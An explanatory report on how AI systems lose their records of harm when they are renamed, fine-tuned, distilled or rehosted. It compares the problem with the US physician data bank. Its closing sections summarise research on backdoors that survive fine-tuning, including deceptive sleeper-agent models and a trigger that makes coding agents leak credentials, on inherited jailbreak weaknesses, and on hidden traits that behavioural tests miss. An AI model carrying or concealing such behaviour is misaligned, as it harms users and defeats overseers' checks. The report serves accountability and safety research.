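# Tracking a harmful AI system after it is renamed, fine-tuned or redeployed

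## How an AI system's record gets lost

When a court, a regulator or a research group finds that an AI system does harm, it records the finding under the name of the product and usually the company that sells it. Others later search for that name, such as an employer deciding whether to buy the system or an authority in another country deciding whether to open its own case. This approach works fairly well for cars, because the maker runs the factory and stamps a number on each vehicle. AI systems are harder to track because the part that produces the harmful behaviour is usually a computer file, which other people can often copy, change and offer under a different name while the original is still in use.

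In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" with no disclosure of its origin. The two chairmen were arguing against Chinese models in American products, but the same thing can happen to a model from any country. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, where Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or has paid one, so if Alibaba found a serious fault in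 Qwen, it would have no contract or invoice identifying Airbnb as a user.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a CV, and computes an output, such as a score. Developers choose its structure, then run a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights largely determine how the model behaves, so anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer effectively has the model.

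A system is one or more models plus whatever people need to use them, such as a chat window or a content filter. An agent is a system whose model also has instructions, memory, tools and permissions, so that it can act, for example by opening an applicant's file and sending the rejection. Two agents with the same weights can behave quite differently. An operator can also replace the model in an agent and leave everything else unchanged.

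People access AI models in two main ways. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface), as Anthropic does with Claude 4. Or it may publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download, run and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. When something goes wrong with a model that a company hosts itself, the company can fix it or switch it off for all customers at once. Nobody can do this with published weights. A download site can remove its copy, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it, and the developer cannot make them install a correction.

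Anyone who has the weights can also turn them into a new model, called a derivative. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, for instance to make a general model better at reading CVs, and changes some or all of the weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, so the result has more than one parent. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run.

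Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, can change its outputs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test on pairs of hosts that offered the same named model at different precisions. The test measured how well a program could tell the hosts apart from their text alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect separation. The score was 1.00 for a Qwen model, 0.85 for a Llama model and 0.67 for a DeepSeek model. Each pair differed in host as well as in precision, so the test cannot isolate the cause, but it does show that two customers who pay for the same named model may receive measurably different behaviour.

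Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another without copying its weights, so a person who can only send questions to a model can still make a derivative of it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users, is an example. OpenAI removed it from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* noted that several wrongful-death lawsuits specifically mentioned the model. The company kept it available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By then, some devoted users were setting up their own versions at home and using the original to train them, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Whether those copies share the traits at issue in the lawsuits is an open question, and a court could not trace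 them by GPT-4o's name or file.

### Names, weights, hosts and borders

Renaming is the easiest way to lose a record, and it need not involve bad faith. A company that builds a product on someone else's model will usually give it a new name, as the coding platform Cursor did with Composer 2, which it built partly on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, holds more than 2 million of them, and Cisco, which makes a tool for comparing models, notes that an uploader can describe a modified copy as "trained from scratch" without anyone checking. Cisco also finds that organisations often keep no clear record of what they changed after downloading a model. A seller may therefore be unable to say where its model came from, even if it is willing to.

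Altering a model's weights causes two problems. First, the obvious way to check whether two files are the same is to compare their hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from each file, but even light fine-tuning changes the hash. Second, the old finding may no longer be true. Bengio and colleagues write that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. That seems right as a starting assumption, but it will not hold for every flaw in every derivative. Fine-tuning can weaken a bias, leave it alone or make it worse. Only a new test can establish which, and a bad record in a model's ancestry is a good reason to run one.

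Italy's dealings with the Chinese developer DeepSeek involved both a change of host and a national border. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, blocked DeepSeek over a lack of information on its use of personal data, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but ThePrint reported that it was still available elsewhere in the EU and in Britain, and that it seemed to work for Italians who had installed it earlier. The DeepSeek companies told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that the EU's data protection regulation did not apply to them. According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, this conflicted with the authority's evidence.

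Meanwhile, anyone could download the weights. DeepSeek's licence allowed other companies to host the model, and Techdirt noted that Microsoft had just announced it would. A new host resolves part of the Garante's complaint, because users' data no longer goes to DeepSeek's servers. But DeepSeek had not revealed what it trained the model on. Techdirt pointed out that if the training data included personal information, users might be able to extract it from the model. Changing the host would not prevent that. An order against the company covers how it runs its own service, but not a fault in the weights once someone else is running them.

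### The same name on a different model

The link between a record and a system can also break when the system changes but keeps its name. A hosted service consists of weights, instructions, filters, settings, software and hardware, and the company can update any of these whenever it chooses. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI reversed it within four days, but the name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, observe that users could not tell which version they were talking to, and that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their results still applied. They find the same problem with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, authorities in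 Europe and the United States took action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy.

Ristea and Mavroudis define the problem using $r(i;c)$, the configuration that someone reaches by using the name $i$ in circumstances $c$, which include the date, the country and the type of account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration for every $c$ in $C$. A safety claim is "bound" if the name it uses leads to a configuration and is stable over all the circumstances in which people will rely on the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound", which means that it may be true of the configuration someone tested, but nobody can get back to that configuration from the name.

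They then checked whether names are stable in practice. For two months in the spring of 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to OpenAI's API under six model names and recorded the code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. No name kept to a single code across the 69,600 observations, even though four of the six included a date, which is supposed to pin the version. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code for any name accounted for at most 18.8% of its observations. An auditor therefore cannot use such a code to confirm that today's model is the one that passed last month's test. Different codes do not necessarily mean different models, because OpenAI does not publicly document exactly what the code covers, and new hardware or software might change it while the weights stay the same.

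Stable names would solve only part of the problem. If two vendors sold identical weights under different names that never changed, customers of one would still have no way to learn of a finding against the other.

Some sellers supply a model other than the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting how they obtain it. They tested 24 connections from three of these services, and 45.83% failed an identity check. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The identity check is probabilistic, and the researchers do not extend the failure rate to the 14 other services they found. The services would also be hard to pursue, because individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17, and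 four had closed by the time of writing. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a subtler practice, in which a provider answers only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, so that no single response reveals the substitution. In all these cases, the advertised model can get a bad record for something another model did.

### Alder, Birch and Cedar

The following chain is invented, so that different methods of tracking can face the same case.

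Alder is an open-weight model. Researchers give it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, find that it marks down people over 50, and publish the finding under the name Alder. A US vendor downloads Alder, fine-tunes it and sells the new version as Birch. A European firm then runs Birch inside Cedar, a recruitment agent that reads applications and ranks the candidates. Employers can access Cedar only over the internet.

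| Name | What it is | Who offers it | Who can examine the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Open-weight model | Its developer, and anyone who has a copy | Anyone |
| Birch | Alder after fine-tuning | A US vendor | The vendor, and any customer to whom it gives a copy |
| Cedar | Agent with Birch inside | A European firm | No outsider |

A woman of 56 applies for a job in Lyon, and Cedar ranks her near the bottom. She may not know that the employer used Cedar. If she does, a search for "Cedar" turns up nothing about age, because the researchers published their finding overseas under the name Alder. This can happen without anyone in the chain lying. She might also be wrong to blame Alder, since the fine-tuning may have removed the age penalty, or the European firm may have replaced Birch last month and kept the name Cedar.

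The age bias is invented too, but a similar dispute is in court. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim against Workday, a US company whose software employers use to screen applicants, and that a federal judge has refused to dismiss discrimination claims in the case. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age claim. These are a defendant's arguments, and the filings do not settle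 whether the software discriminated. But even with one vendor and one brand name, the parties disagree about which system, if any, assessed whom.

For Cedar, any tracking scheme would have to answer five questions:

1. Is this the same system? The researchers tested Alder and nothing else. Someone has to decide how much fine-tuning, and how much added software, it takes before their finding no longer counts against Cedar.
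2. Who says so? The US vendor knows that Birch came from Alder, and it has a commercial reason to leave that out of the brochure.
3. Who can check? Anyone can inspect Alder's weights. An outsider who doubts the European firm's account of Cedar can only submit CVs and look at the rankings.
4. Who must be told? The researchers could write to Alder's developer, who may never have heard of Birch. The employers who use Cedar, and the applicants it has already ranked, are further off still.
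5. Who can act? Alder's developer cannot recall the copies. The vendor can stop selling Birch, and the European firm can switch Cedar off this afternoon, but an authority with power over one of them may have none over the other.

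## What registries of licensed doctors can and cannot follow

American medicine has a similar problem with doctors who move. Each state's medical board licenses doctors, and each hospital separately decides which of them may treat patients there, a permission known as clinical privileges. A surgeon can hold licences from several states and work at several hospitals. Until 1990, a hospital that withdrew a surgeon's privileges had no systematic way to warn the next hospital.

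Congress tried to fix this with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. A House committee had complained that bad physicians "find it all too easy to move to different hospitals or states", according to *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (Levine and Wolfe, 2009), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The Act created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), which opened in September 1990 and which the federal health department still runs. It collects reports about individual doctors and other practitioners and releases them to organisations deciding whether to hire or license someone.

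### How the data bank works

The NPDB depends on five functions, and a registry of AI models would need some version of each.

1. **A stable identifier.** A hospital's report must give the doctor's name, date of birth, medical school, year of graduation and licence numbers, and the Social Security number if the hospital lawfully has it, under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Reporting adverse actions taken against clinical privileges*. A new surname or address will not hide a doctor for long. The NPDB takes reports even on dead doctors, because an impostor could assume a dead doctor's identity, according to NPDB's *Chapter E*.
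2. **A duty to report.** State boards must report action against a licence, malpractice insurers must report payments, and prosecutors must report health-care convictions. Hospitals must report when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. They must also report a doctor who gives up privileges during an investigation or to avoid one. The deadline is 30 days, and the NPDB keeps each report permanently unless someone corrects or voids it.
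3. **A duty to check.** Hospitals must search the NPDB when a doctor applies to them and every two years after that. State boards may search it but do not have to. Patients may not. The only exceptions to the ban on public access are for people looking up their own records and, under narrow conditions, for plaintiffs suing a hospital, according to NPDB guidance. Levine and Wolfe attribute the secrecy to resistance from the American Medical Association and other health-care organisations.
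4. **A record that crosses borders.** A hospital sends a copy of its report to the board of the state where the hospital is. If the doctor also has a licence in another state, the board there has to search for the report or enrol the doctor in an alert service, which sends an email within 24 hours, according to NPDB's *Continuous Query*. The boards' own federation runs a second database that can alert every state where a disciplined doctor holds a licence, but boards supply it unevenly, according to *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*
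5. **A consequence.** The NPDB cannot discipline anyone. Its purpose is to "augment, not replace" other checks, in the words of an archived NPDB page. A board still has to suspend the licence, or a hospital has to turn the doctor away.

Searching the NPDB sometimes changes an organisation's decision. In a survey of users whose searches had turned up a report, about 9% said they would have decided differently without it. Applied to the matches in 2007, that rate gives roughly 48,000 changed decisions that year. Respondents were guessing what they would otherwise have done, but even a much smaller number would mean that the NPDB stops some doctors from starting afresh. According to the NPDB, searches released more than 2.5 million reports in 2024.

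### Where it fails

Levine and Wolfe found that 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported anyone to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) by the end of 2007. The billing company Coronis Health (2023) cites a government figure of about 45%, and the Dallas television station WFAA put it at about half of 6,500 hospitals. The 45% figure is weak evidence of improvement, because a hospital that filed a single report in 1991 and none since still counts as having reported. A hospital with no reports hasn't necessarily broken the law, since a small one may have had nobody to report. The totals are stronger evidence of underreporting. Before the NPDB opened, the government expected 5,000 hospital reports a year and the American Medical Association expected 10,000, but hospitals filed an average of 650.

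One reason is the 30-day threshold. Some hospitals kept penalties under 31 days to avoid reporting them, and a medical board official told Public Citizen that others had doctors take a "leave of absence". NPDB officials have tried to close some of these gaps. NPDB's *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions* tells hospitals to judge a restriction by its effect, not its name, and to report a doctor who resigns during an investigation, even if the doctor did not know about the investigation. But hospitals still do not have to report a suspension that really lasts only 29 days.

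A hospital can also avoid having to report a doctor by not investigating. At Redding Medical Center in California, two physicians performed unnecessary heart surgery on hundreds of patients between 1992 and 2002. Levine and Wolfe say the hospital neither reviewed the heart programme nor disciplined the two, because one of them had prestige and the operations brought in money. The hospital may not have breached its duty to report, since that duty begins only once a hospital has acted or opened an investigation.

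A hospital that "substantially" fails to report can lose, for three years, the Act's protection against lawsuits over its disciplinary reviews. By November 2008, no hospital had ever lost it. Officials at the agency that runs the NPDB replied that whenever they contacted a hospital about a suspected gap, they got either a report or a satisfactory explanation. But they usually found those hospitals through the press or court records, so a hospital that kept a case out of both ran little risk of being caught. Health plans, unlike hospitals, face a fine for each action they fail to report, according to Hooper Lundy's *HHS Releases Revisions to National Practitioner Data Bank Guidebook*.

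NPDB officials have had more success with state boards. According to the NPDB, they compare the disciplinary actions that boards make public with the reports that boards file. In July 2010 they judged only 33.8% of the boards they had reviewed to be compliant. Two years later they put compliance at 93%, though by then they were counting professions instead of boards. Hospitals are harder to audit because they do not usually publish their disciplinary decisions. Since 2018 officials have relied on hospitals to attest that they have filed every report they should.

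Reports sometimes go missing through administrative mistakes. *Veterans Health Care* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 104 practitioners at five veterans' medical facilities between January 2020 and July 2024. Staff never began the process of deciding whether to report seven of them, despite documented concerns about their care. One facility had put a practitioner on the wrong type of suspension, so when the practitioner resigned during the investigation, nobody considered a report to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). Of 28 reports to state boards, 18 missed the 100-day target and took between 104 and 763 days. Another facility suspended all of a practitioner's privileges but still let the practitioner treat patients. Staff blamed turnover, poor guidance and limited training, among other things. GAO warns that findings from five facilities cannot be generalized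 to the whole system, but a new registry would probably have the same failures.

Even when a report is in the NPDB, a board may not look for it. In 2018 the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and MedPage Today found numerous physicians who had resumed practising in one state after a different state had restricted or revoked their licences. Some doctors who moved this way had bungled surgery or had sex with patients, according to KFF Health News' *Antiquated System Shrouded In Secrecy Keeps Patients In The Dark*. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018) reports the investigation's finding that 30 of the country's 63 medical boards searched the NPDB fewer than 100 times in 2017, and 13 did not search it at all. Together, the boards license about 950,000 doctors and made 137,000 searches, more than two-thirds of them by Wyoming and Florida.

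Cost does not seem to explain this. At the current price of $2.50 per doctor per year, alerts on all 950,000 would cost about $2.4 million a year. The lack of a legal duty does not fully explain it either, because two-thirds of all searches in 2007 were optional. Many of those probably came from health plans, which risk their own money and accreditation when they take on a bad doctor.

Some boards ask applicants to supply their own NPDB records instead. NPDB (2025) warned them that applicants had recently altered paper copies to hide reports. It also reminded boards that other organisations forward them only some of the reports the NPDB holds, and advised them to enrol every licensee in its alert service. Enrolments by all types of organisation had already doubled to 6.6 million in the five years to 2023. On 4 December 2026 the NPDB merged one-off searches of individuals into the alert service.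 Each search now starts an enrolment of up to a year, but users can end it as soon as they have the first result. The change did not require boards to search the NPDB. Public Citizen wants Congress to require this and to open doctors' records to the public.

A medical board does not have to act on what it knows about a doctor's record. In October 2025 the North Carolina board disciplined a dermatologist over surgery that left a 13-year-old boy disfigured. The operation took place in Georgia, where the doctor mainly practises. *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026) reports that Georgia's regulators found nothing that merited public discipline. His public profile in Georgia is clean, with no mention of the North Carolina order or of a reprimand from Tennessee in 2023.

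*State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* (Levine, Oshel and Wolfe, 2011) identified 5,887 US physicians whom hospitals or similar bodies had disciplined at least once but against whom state boards had taken no licensing action. Hospital reviewers had called 220 of them an immediate threat to health or safety. The study could not determine how many boards had ignored a report and how many had never received it. The problem may therefore be that boards did not act on reports, or that records were not shared across borders.

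Boards also differ widely in how often they act. From 2021 to 2023, Ohio's board took 1.82 serious disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, and Indiana's took 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors are 11 times worse, so a clean record probably means less in Indiana than in Ohio. Georgia licenses about 55,000 physicians and took an average of 13.3 serious actions a year from 2023 to 2025, the second-lowest rate in the country, according to Teegardin's *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (2026). The board's director says it has too few staff to keep up with its cases and plans to ask for 25 more.

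### How a model differs from a doctor

No one lost track of who the doctor was in any of these cases. The NPDB misses a great deal even though it can identify doctors with little effort. An AI registry would also have to find a way to identify each system.

A doctor is one person, with a date of birth and a graduation year that no employer can edit, whereas a model's seller chooses its name and light fine-tuning changes its hash. Whoever set up a registry of AI systems would have to decide whether an entry refers to a file of weights, everything anyone has made from that file, an agent or a company. Companies are the easiest to identify, but an entry against Birch's vendor would not warn anyone about a second vendor's product built on Alder.

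When a medical board suspends a surgeon, the suspension applies to every operation that surgeon might perform in the state. An AI system can be copied, so Alder may be running at hundreds of companies at once, under names its developer has never heard. Copying also makes evidence from one deployment more useful for judging another. Two companies that run identical weights with identical settings should get much the same behaviour, so a finding against one is strong evidence about the other, whereas a botched operation is only weak evidence about the same surgeon's next one. Testers can also put thousands of paired CVs through a model, while no board can make a surgeon repeat an operation thousands of times. Medical boards therefore have to rely on a doctor's history, but an AI registry could use history mainly to decide what to test.

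Doctors do not merge, and a surgeon's trainees start with clean records even if they have picked up bad habits, so the NPDB has never needed a rule for passing records on. Birch, however, may have inherited Alder's age penalty through its weights, and a merger of Alder with two other models might contain a weaker version of it. If derivatives never took on their parent's record, a developer could shed a record with an afternoon of fine-tuning, but a rule that automatically passed the record to every derivative would mark some harmless models as dangerous.

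Permanent records suit doctors because a doctor remains the same person throughout a career. A company can replace a hosted model overnight and keep its name, so a permanent entry under that name might attach the old model's fault to its repaired replacement. When a hospital changes or lifts a restriction on a doctor, it must file a revision to its earlier report to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). An AI registry could require the same after a fix, provided that each entry identified the version. Reports would also have to arrive much faster than they do for doctors. Malpractice reports on serious surgical errors arrive a median of three years after the event, according to *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, and by then a company may have replaced its model several times.

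The largest difference between doctors and AI models is that a medical board can bar a doctor from practising. Doctors need a licence and usually a hospital to operate in, and hospitals must check the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) before letting them practise there. The threat of losing a career also gives other doctors a reason to be careful. An open-weight model needs only a computer to run, and penalties cannot deter it. An authority can bar a company from selling or using the model, but this does not affect the copies other people hold.

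### Where the comparison holds

The comparison works much better for the organisations that have to report. A vendor that suspects an age penalty in Birch is in much the same position as Redding Medical Center. The vendor knows more than anyone outside, earns money from the product, and would create evidence against itself by investigating. Any AI provider with a duty to report incidents will be tempted not to investigate for the same reasons.

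The NPDB's history suggests how such companies would respond. If they had to report only suspensions of at least a certain length, some would make their suspensions shorter. If the only penalty were so drastic that officials never imposed it, companies would learn to take it less seriously. A smaller fine for each missing report would probably work better. Officials would also need a source other than the company to check its reports against. They have one for state boards but mostly lack one for hospitals. Outside testing could provide one for open-weight models, but testers of a hosted agent such as Cedar would depend much more on the company's cooperation.

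Suppose the NPDB's rules applied to Alder, Birch and Cedar. The researchers who found the age penalty could not file a report, because the NPDB accepts reports only from certain kinds of organisation. The US vendor would have to report a restriction on Birch only if it lasted more than 30 days, so it could withdraw Birch for four weeks and patch it without reporting it. If the vendor did report, the copy would go to an authority in its own state and not to one in France. If the law treated the employer in Lyon like a hospital, the employer would have to search for Cedar before using it, but would find nothing unless someone had recorded that Cedar runs on Birch. The woman whom Cedar ranked near the bottom would not be allowed to search.

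## When a modified model counts as the same system

Two AI systems can be "the same" in at least four ways. Their files can be identical, with matching hashes. One can descend from the other, meaning someone made its weights from the other's. They can give similar outputs for the same inputs. Or they can share a product name.

These tests often disagree about the same pair of models. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA have the same structure and split text into the same units, but their developers trained each from scratch, so neither descends from the other. A fine-tuned model may keep most of its parent's weights and still behave very differently.

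### What counts as descent

Cisco found that reviewers could label the same pair of models "related" or "independent" and both have defensible reasons. It therefore published a definition, which it calls the Model Provenance Constitution. Two models have a provenance link if at least one of five conditions holds:

1. **Direct descent.** Someone began training one model from the other's finished weights, as in fine-tuning.
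2. **Indirect descent.** Someone distilled one model from the other.
3. **Mechanical transformation.** Someone quantised, pruned, merged or reformatted the weights without further training. Pruning means deleting some of them.
4. **Identity.** One file is an exact copy of the other.
5. **Transitivity.** Any chain of these steps connects the two. If a customer quantises Birch, the result still descends from Alder.

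The constitution also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count, such as a shared structure or a shared training objective. Two sizes of Llama 2 have no link either, because Meta trained each separately. Cisco wants to avoid a definition that would flag every model with a similar design. But a definition based on descent can miss models that share a fault. If Alder learned its age penalty from old hiring decisions, an unrelated model trained on the same decisions could have the same penalty.

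The hardest line to draw is between distillation, which counts, and training on synthetic data, which does not count on its own. Synthetic data is model-written text that a developer uses as training examples. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of them from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and others from Llama's weights or its own. It also used Qwen models to produce synthetic data. Only the models built from Qwen's weights descend from Qwen under the constitution.

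Cisco seems to count distillation as a link between models because distillation aims to reproduce a particular teacher, so what the teacher learned directly shapes the student's weights. Synthetic data may be a small part of a large mixture from many models, and Cisco does not treat shared data as a link. The distinction is hard to draw, because one standard form of distillation trains a student on text sampled from its teacher. Cisco lists synthetic data among the areas where it expects to revise the definition.

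To link two models, Cisco requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, a direct check of the weights, or an authoritative outside analysis. A similar name or structure is not enough. If the evidence is ambiguous, reviewers should label the models independent, since a mistaken link could lead to someone being falsely accused of breaking a licence.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four tests to cases a registry would handle in practice. Each row compares a new system with the one researchers originally tested.

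| New system | Identical files? | Descent? | Similar behaviour? | Same name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same settings | No |
| Quantised copy | No | Yes | Usually close, but can differ measurably | Often |
| Light fine-tune | No | Yes | Often, but not for every trait | Usually not |
| Merge of two models | No | Yes, from both | Uncertain | Usually not |
| Distilled student that shares no weights | No | Yes, under Cisco's definition | In part | Usually not |
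| Same weights under new instructions | Yes | Yes | Can differ sharply | Either |
| New model under an old name | No | Not necessarily | Unknown | Yes |

An authority can't find a renamed copy by its old name or an altered copy by its original hash. A system's behaviour is closest to what an applicant or an employer cares about, but learning about it requires testing, and nobody can test every system for every fault. An authority can establish which model a system descends from before anyone runs a test, and can then use that to decide which systems to test first.

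The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect, so a fixed amount of change would be a poor test of whether a derivative still counts as the same model. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a harmless fine-tune raised the rate of answers that a safety classifier marked as unsafe by 14.1 points. Random changes of the same size to the same weights raised the rate by 0.3 points in one trial and lowered it by 0.3 points in another. The amount of training data is not a reliable guide either. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards. EU law's threshold, "substantial modification", concerns a system's compliance and intended purpose, not the number of weights that changed.

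### The inheritance argument

Suppose researchers have found that model A does harm, and a vendor sells a derivative, B. The case for holding the finding against B goes like this:

1. B descends from A.
2. A's harm came from its weights.
3. The harmful trait survived the change from A to B.
4. So the finding against A bears on B.

The three premises together imply that B has the trait, but in practice each is only probable, so the finding makes it more likely that B has the trait but doesn't prove it.

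The premise that one model descends from another is the easiest to settle when the vendor cooperates, since the vendor knows which model it started from. Otherwise, investigators can compare the two models' weights or outputs, though Chang and colleagues treat a close match as evidence of descent, not proof. They also point out that a new publisher's label or further training does not show that a model is independent of its source.

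The premise about weights fails when the harm came from something outside the model, such as its instructions, a missing filter or an operator's handling of personal data. A new vendor's product may not share any of these. Researchers can check an open-weight model by running it with several sets of instructions. If the harm appears under all of them, the weights are the likely source. Outsiders usually cannot do this with a hosted product.

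The third premise, that the trait survived, is the one on which most cases will turn, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

### Planted behaviours and inherited weaknesses

Some of the strongest evidence that behaviours can survive changes to a model involves backdoors, which are behaviours that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Chang and colleagues cite three early results. In 2020, Keita Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a model's weights could outlast fine-tuning by its next owner. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively or to respond to triggers, and found that these behaviours could persist through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on inputs meant to provoke them. Also in 2024, Pengzhou Cheng and colleagues used distillation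 to pass specially built backdoors from a teacher model to a student model.

More recent work suggests that whether a planted behaviour survives further training depends heavily on how it was planted. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies coding agents with a backdoor that makes them issue a command to leak login credentials when they encounter a certain comment. In a model with 7 billion weights, an ordinary backdoor still worked 20% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and after the reinforcement learning that followed. A backdoor designed to last worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In a larger model, the ordinary backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, so later training does not always weaken a behaviour.

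Most faults are accidental, and some of these also survive fine-tuning. In *One Leak Away* (2025), researchers wrote jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, against several pretrained models. They then tried the jailbreaks on five fine-tuned versions of each model and found that these versions had inherited the weaknesses.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass from a teacher to a student through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, they gave a teacher model the instruction "You love owls" and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student picked the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as Gisler, He and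 Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Teachers that Cloud's team had trained to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and extended it to politicians, actors and chess moves. In one test with a Qwen model, they told the teacher to love Donald Trump and trained a student on its numbers. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a control student. As in the other tests, the control's teacher had not been given the instruction. Inspecting the training data would probably not have revealed the problem. A classifier trained to tell one teacher's number sequences from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

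The effect was inconsistent. A model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher supposedly preferred. Gisler and colleagues also got mixed results when they had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a control, and 18.1 points more often even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The same method had no statistically significant effect for owls.

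Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student can turn apparently meaningless patterns back into a trait only if both models have the same internal connections between the patterns and the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with a comparison of the open models Qwen and OLMo. An internal signal for a trait in one model was less effective for recognising text that the other had produced under the influence of the same trait.

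A student built on different weights is therefore less likely to pick up a trait in this hidden way, but it can still learn one that is visible in its training data. If a company trained an unrelated model on Alder's scores for real CVs, the scores would contain the age penalty, and the model could learn it like any other pattern.

These experiments also complicate the premise that A's harm came from its weights. In most of them, the teacher's preference came only from its instructions. The student never saw those instructions, but training put the preference into its weights. A harmful instruction in one product could therefore become a fault in another's weights. A record that the student was "fine-tuned from Qwen" would be accurate but would omit the source of the fault. So a registry should record which models produced a system's training data and under what instructions, even though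 synthetic data alone does not count as descent under Cisco's definition.

### Whether inherited traits fade or hide

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and had each produce number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of numbers and repeated the process with that student as the next teacher. The three fine-tuned models mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three chains for teachers whose output mostly passed a filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher produced so few usable numbers that the trait disappeared.

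Vo and colleagues then removed Qwen's default instruction, a short text telling the model that it is a helpful assistant called Qwen. The tenth-generation students no longer mentioned owls in any of 180 answers. To find out whether the trait had gone, the researchers also measured the models' internal activity:

$$\pi(M,q)=\hat{v}\cdot\left[h(M,q)-h(\text{base},q)\right]$$

Here $h(M,q)$ is the internal state of model $M$ after it has read question $q$, "base" is the original Qwen model, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction in which owl training had moved the teachers of the other two chains. A positive $\pi$ means the student has moved the same way. $\pi$ was positive for every question, at 26% to 29% of the teacher's own value. When the researchers added a student's internal shift to the original model, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, still without the default instruction.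 The trait had remained in the weights, but the behavioural test could not detect it under those conditions.

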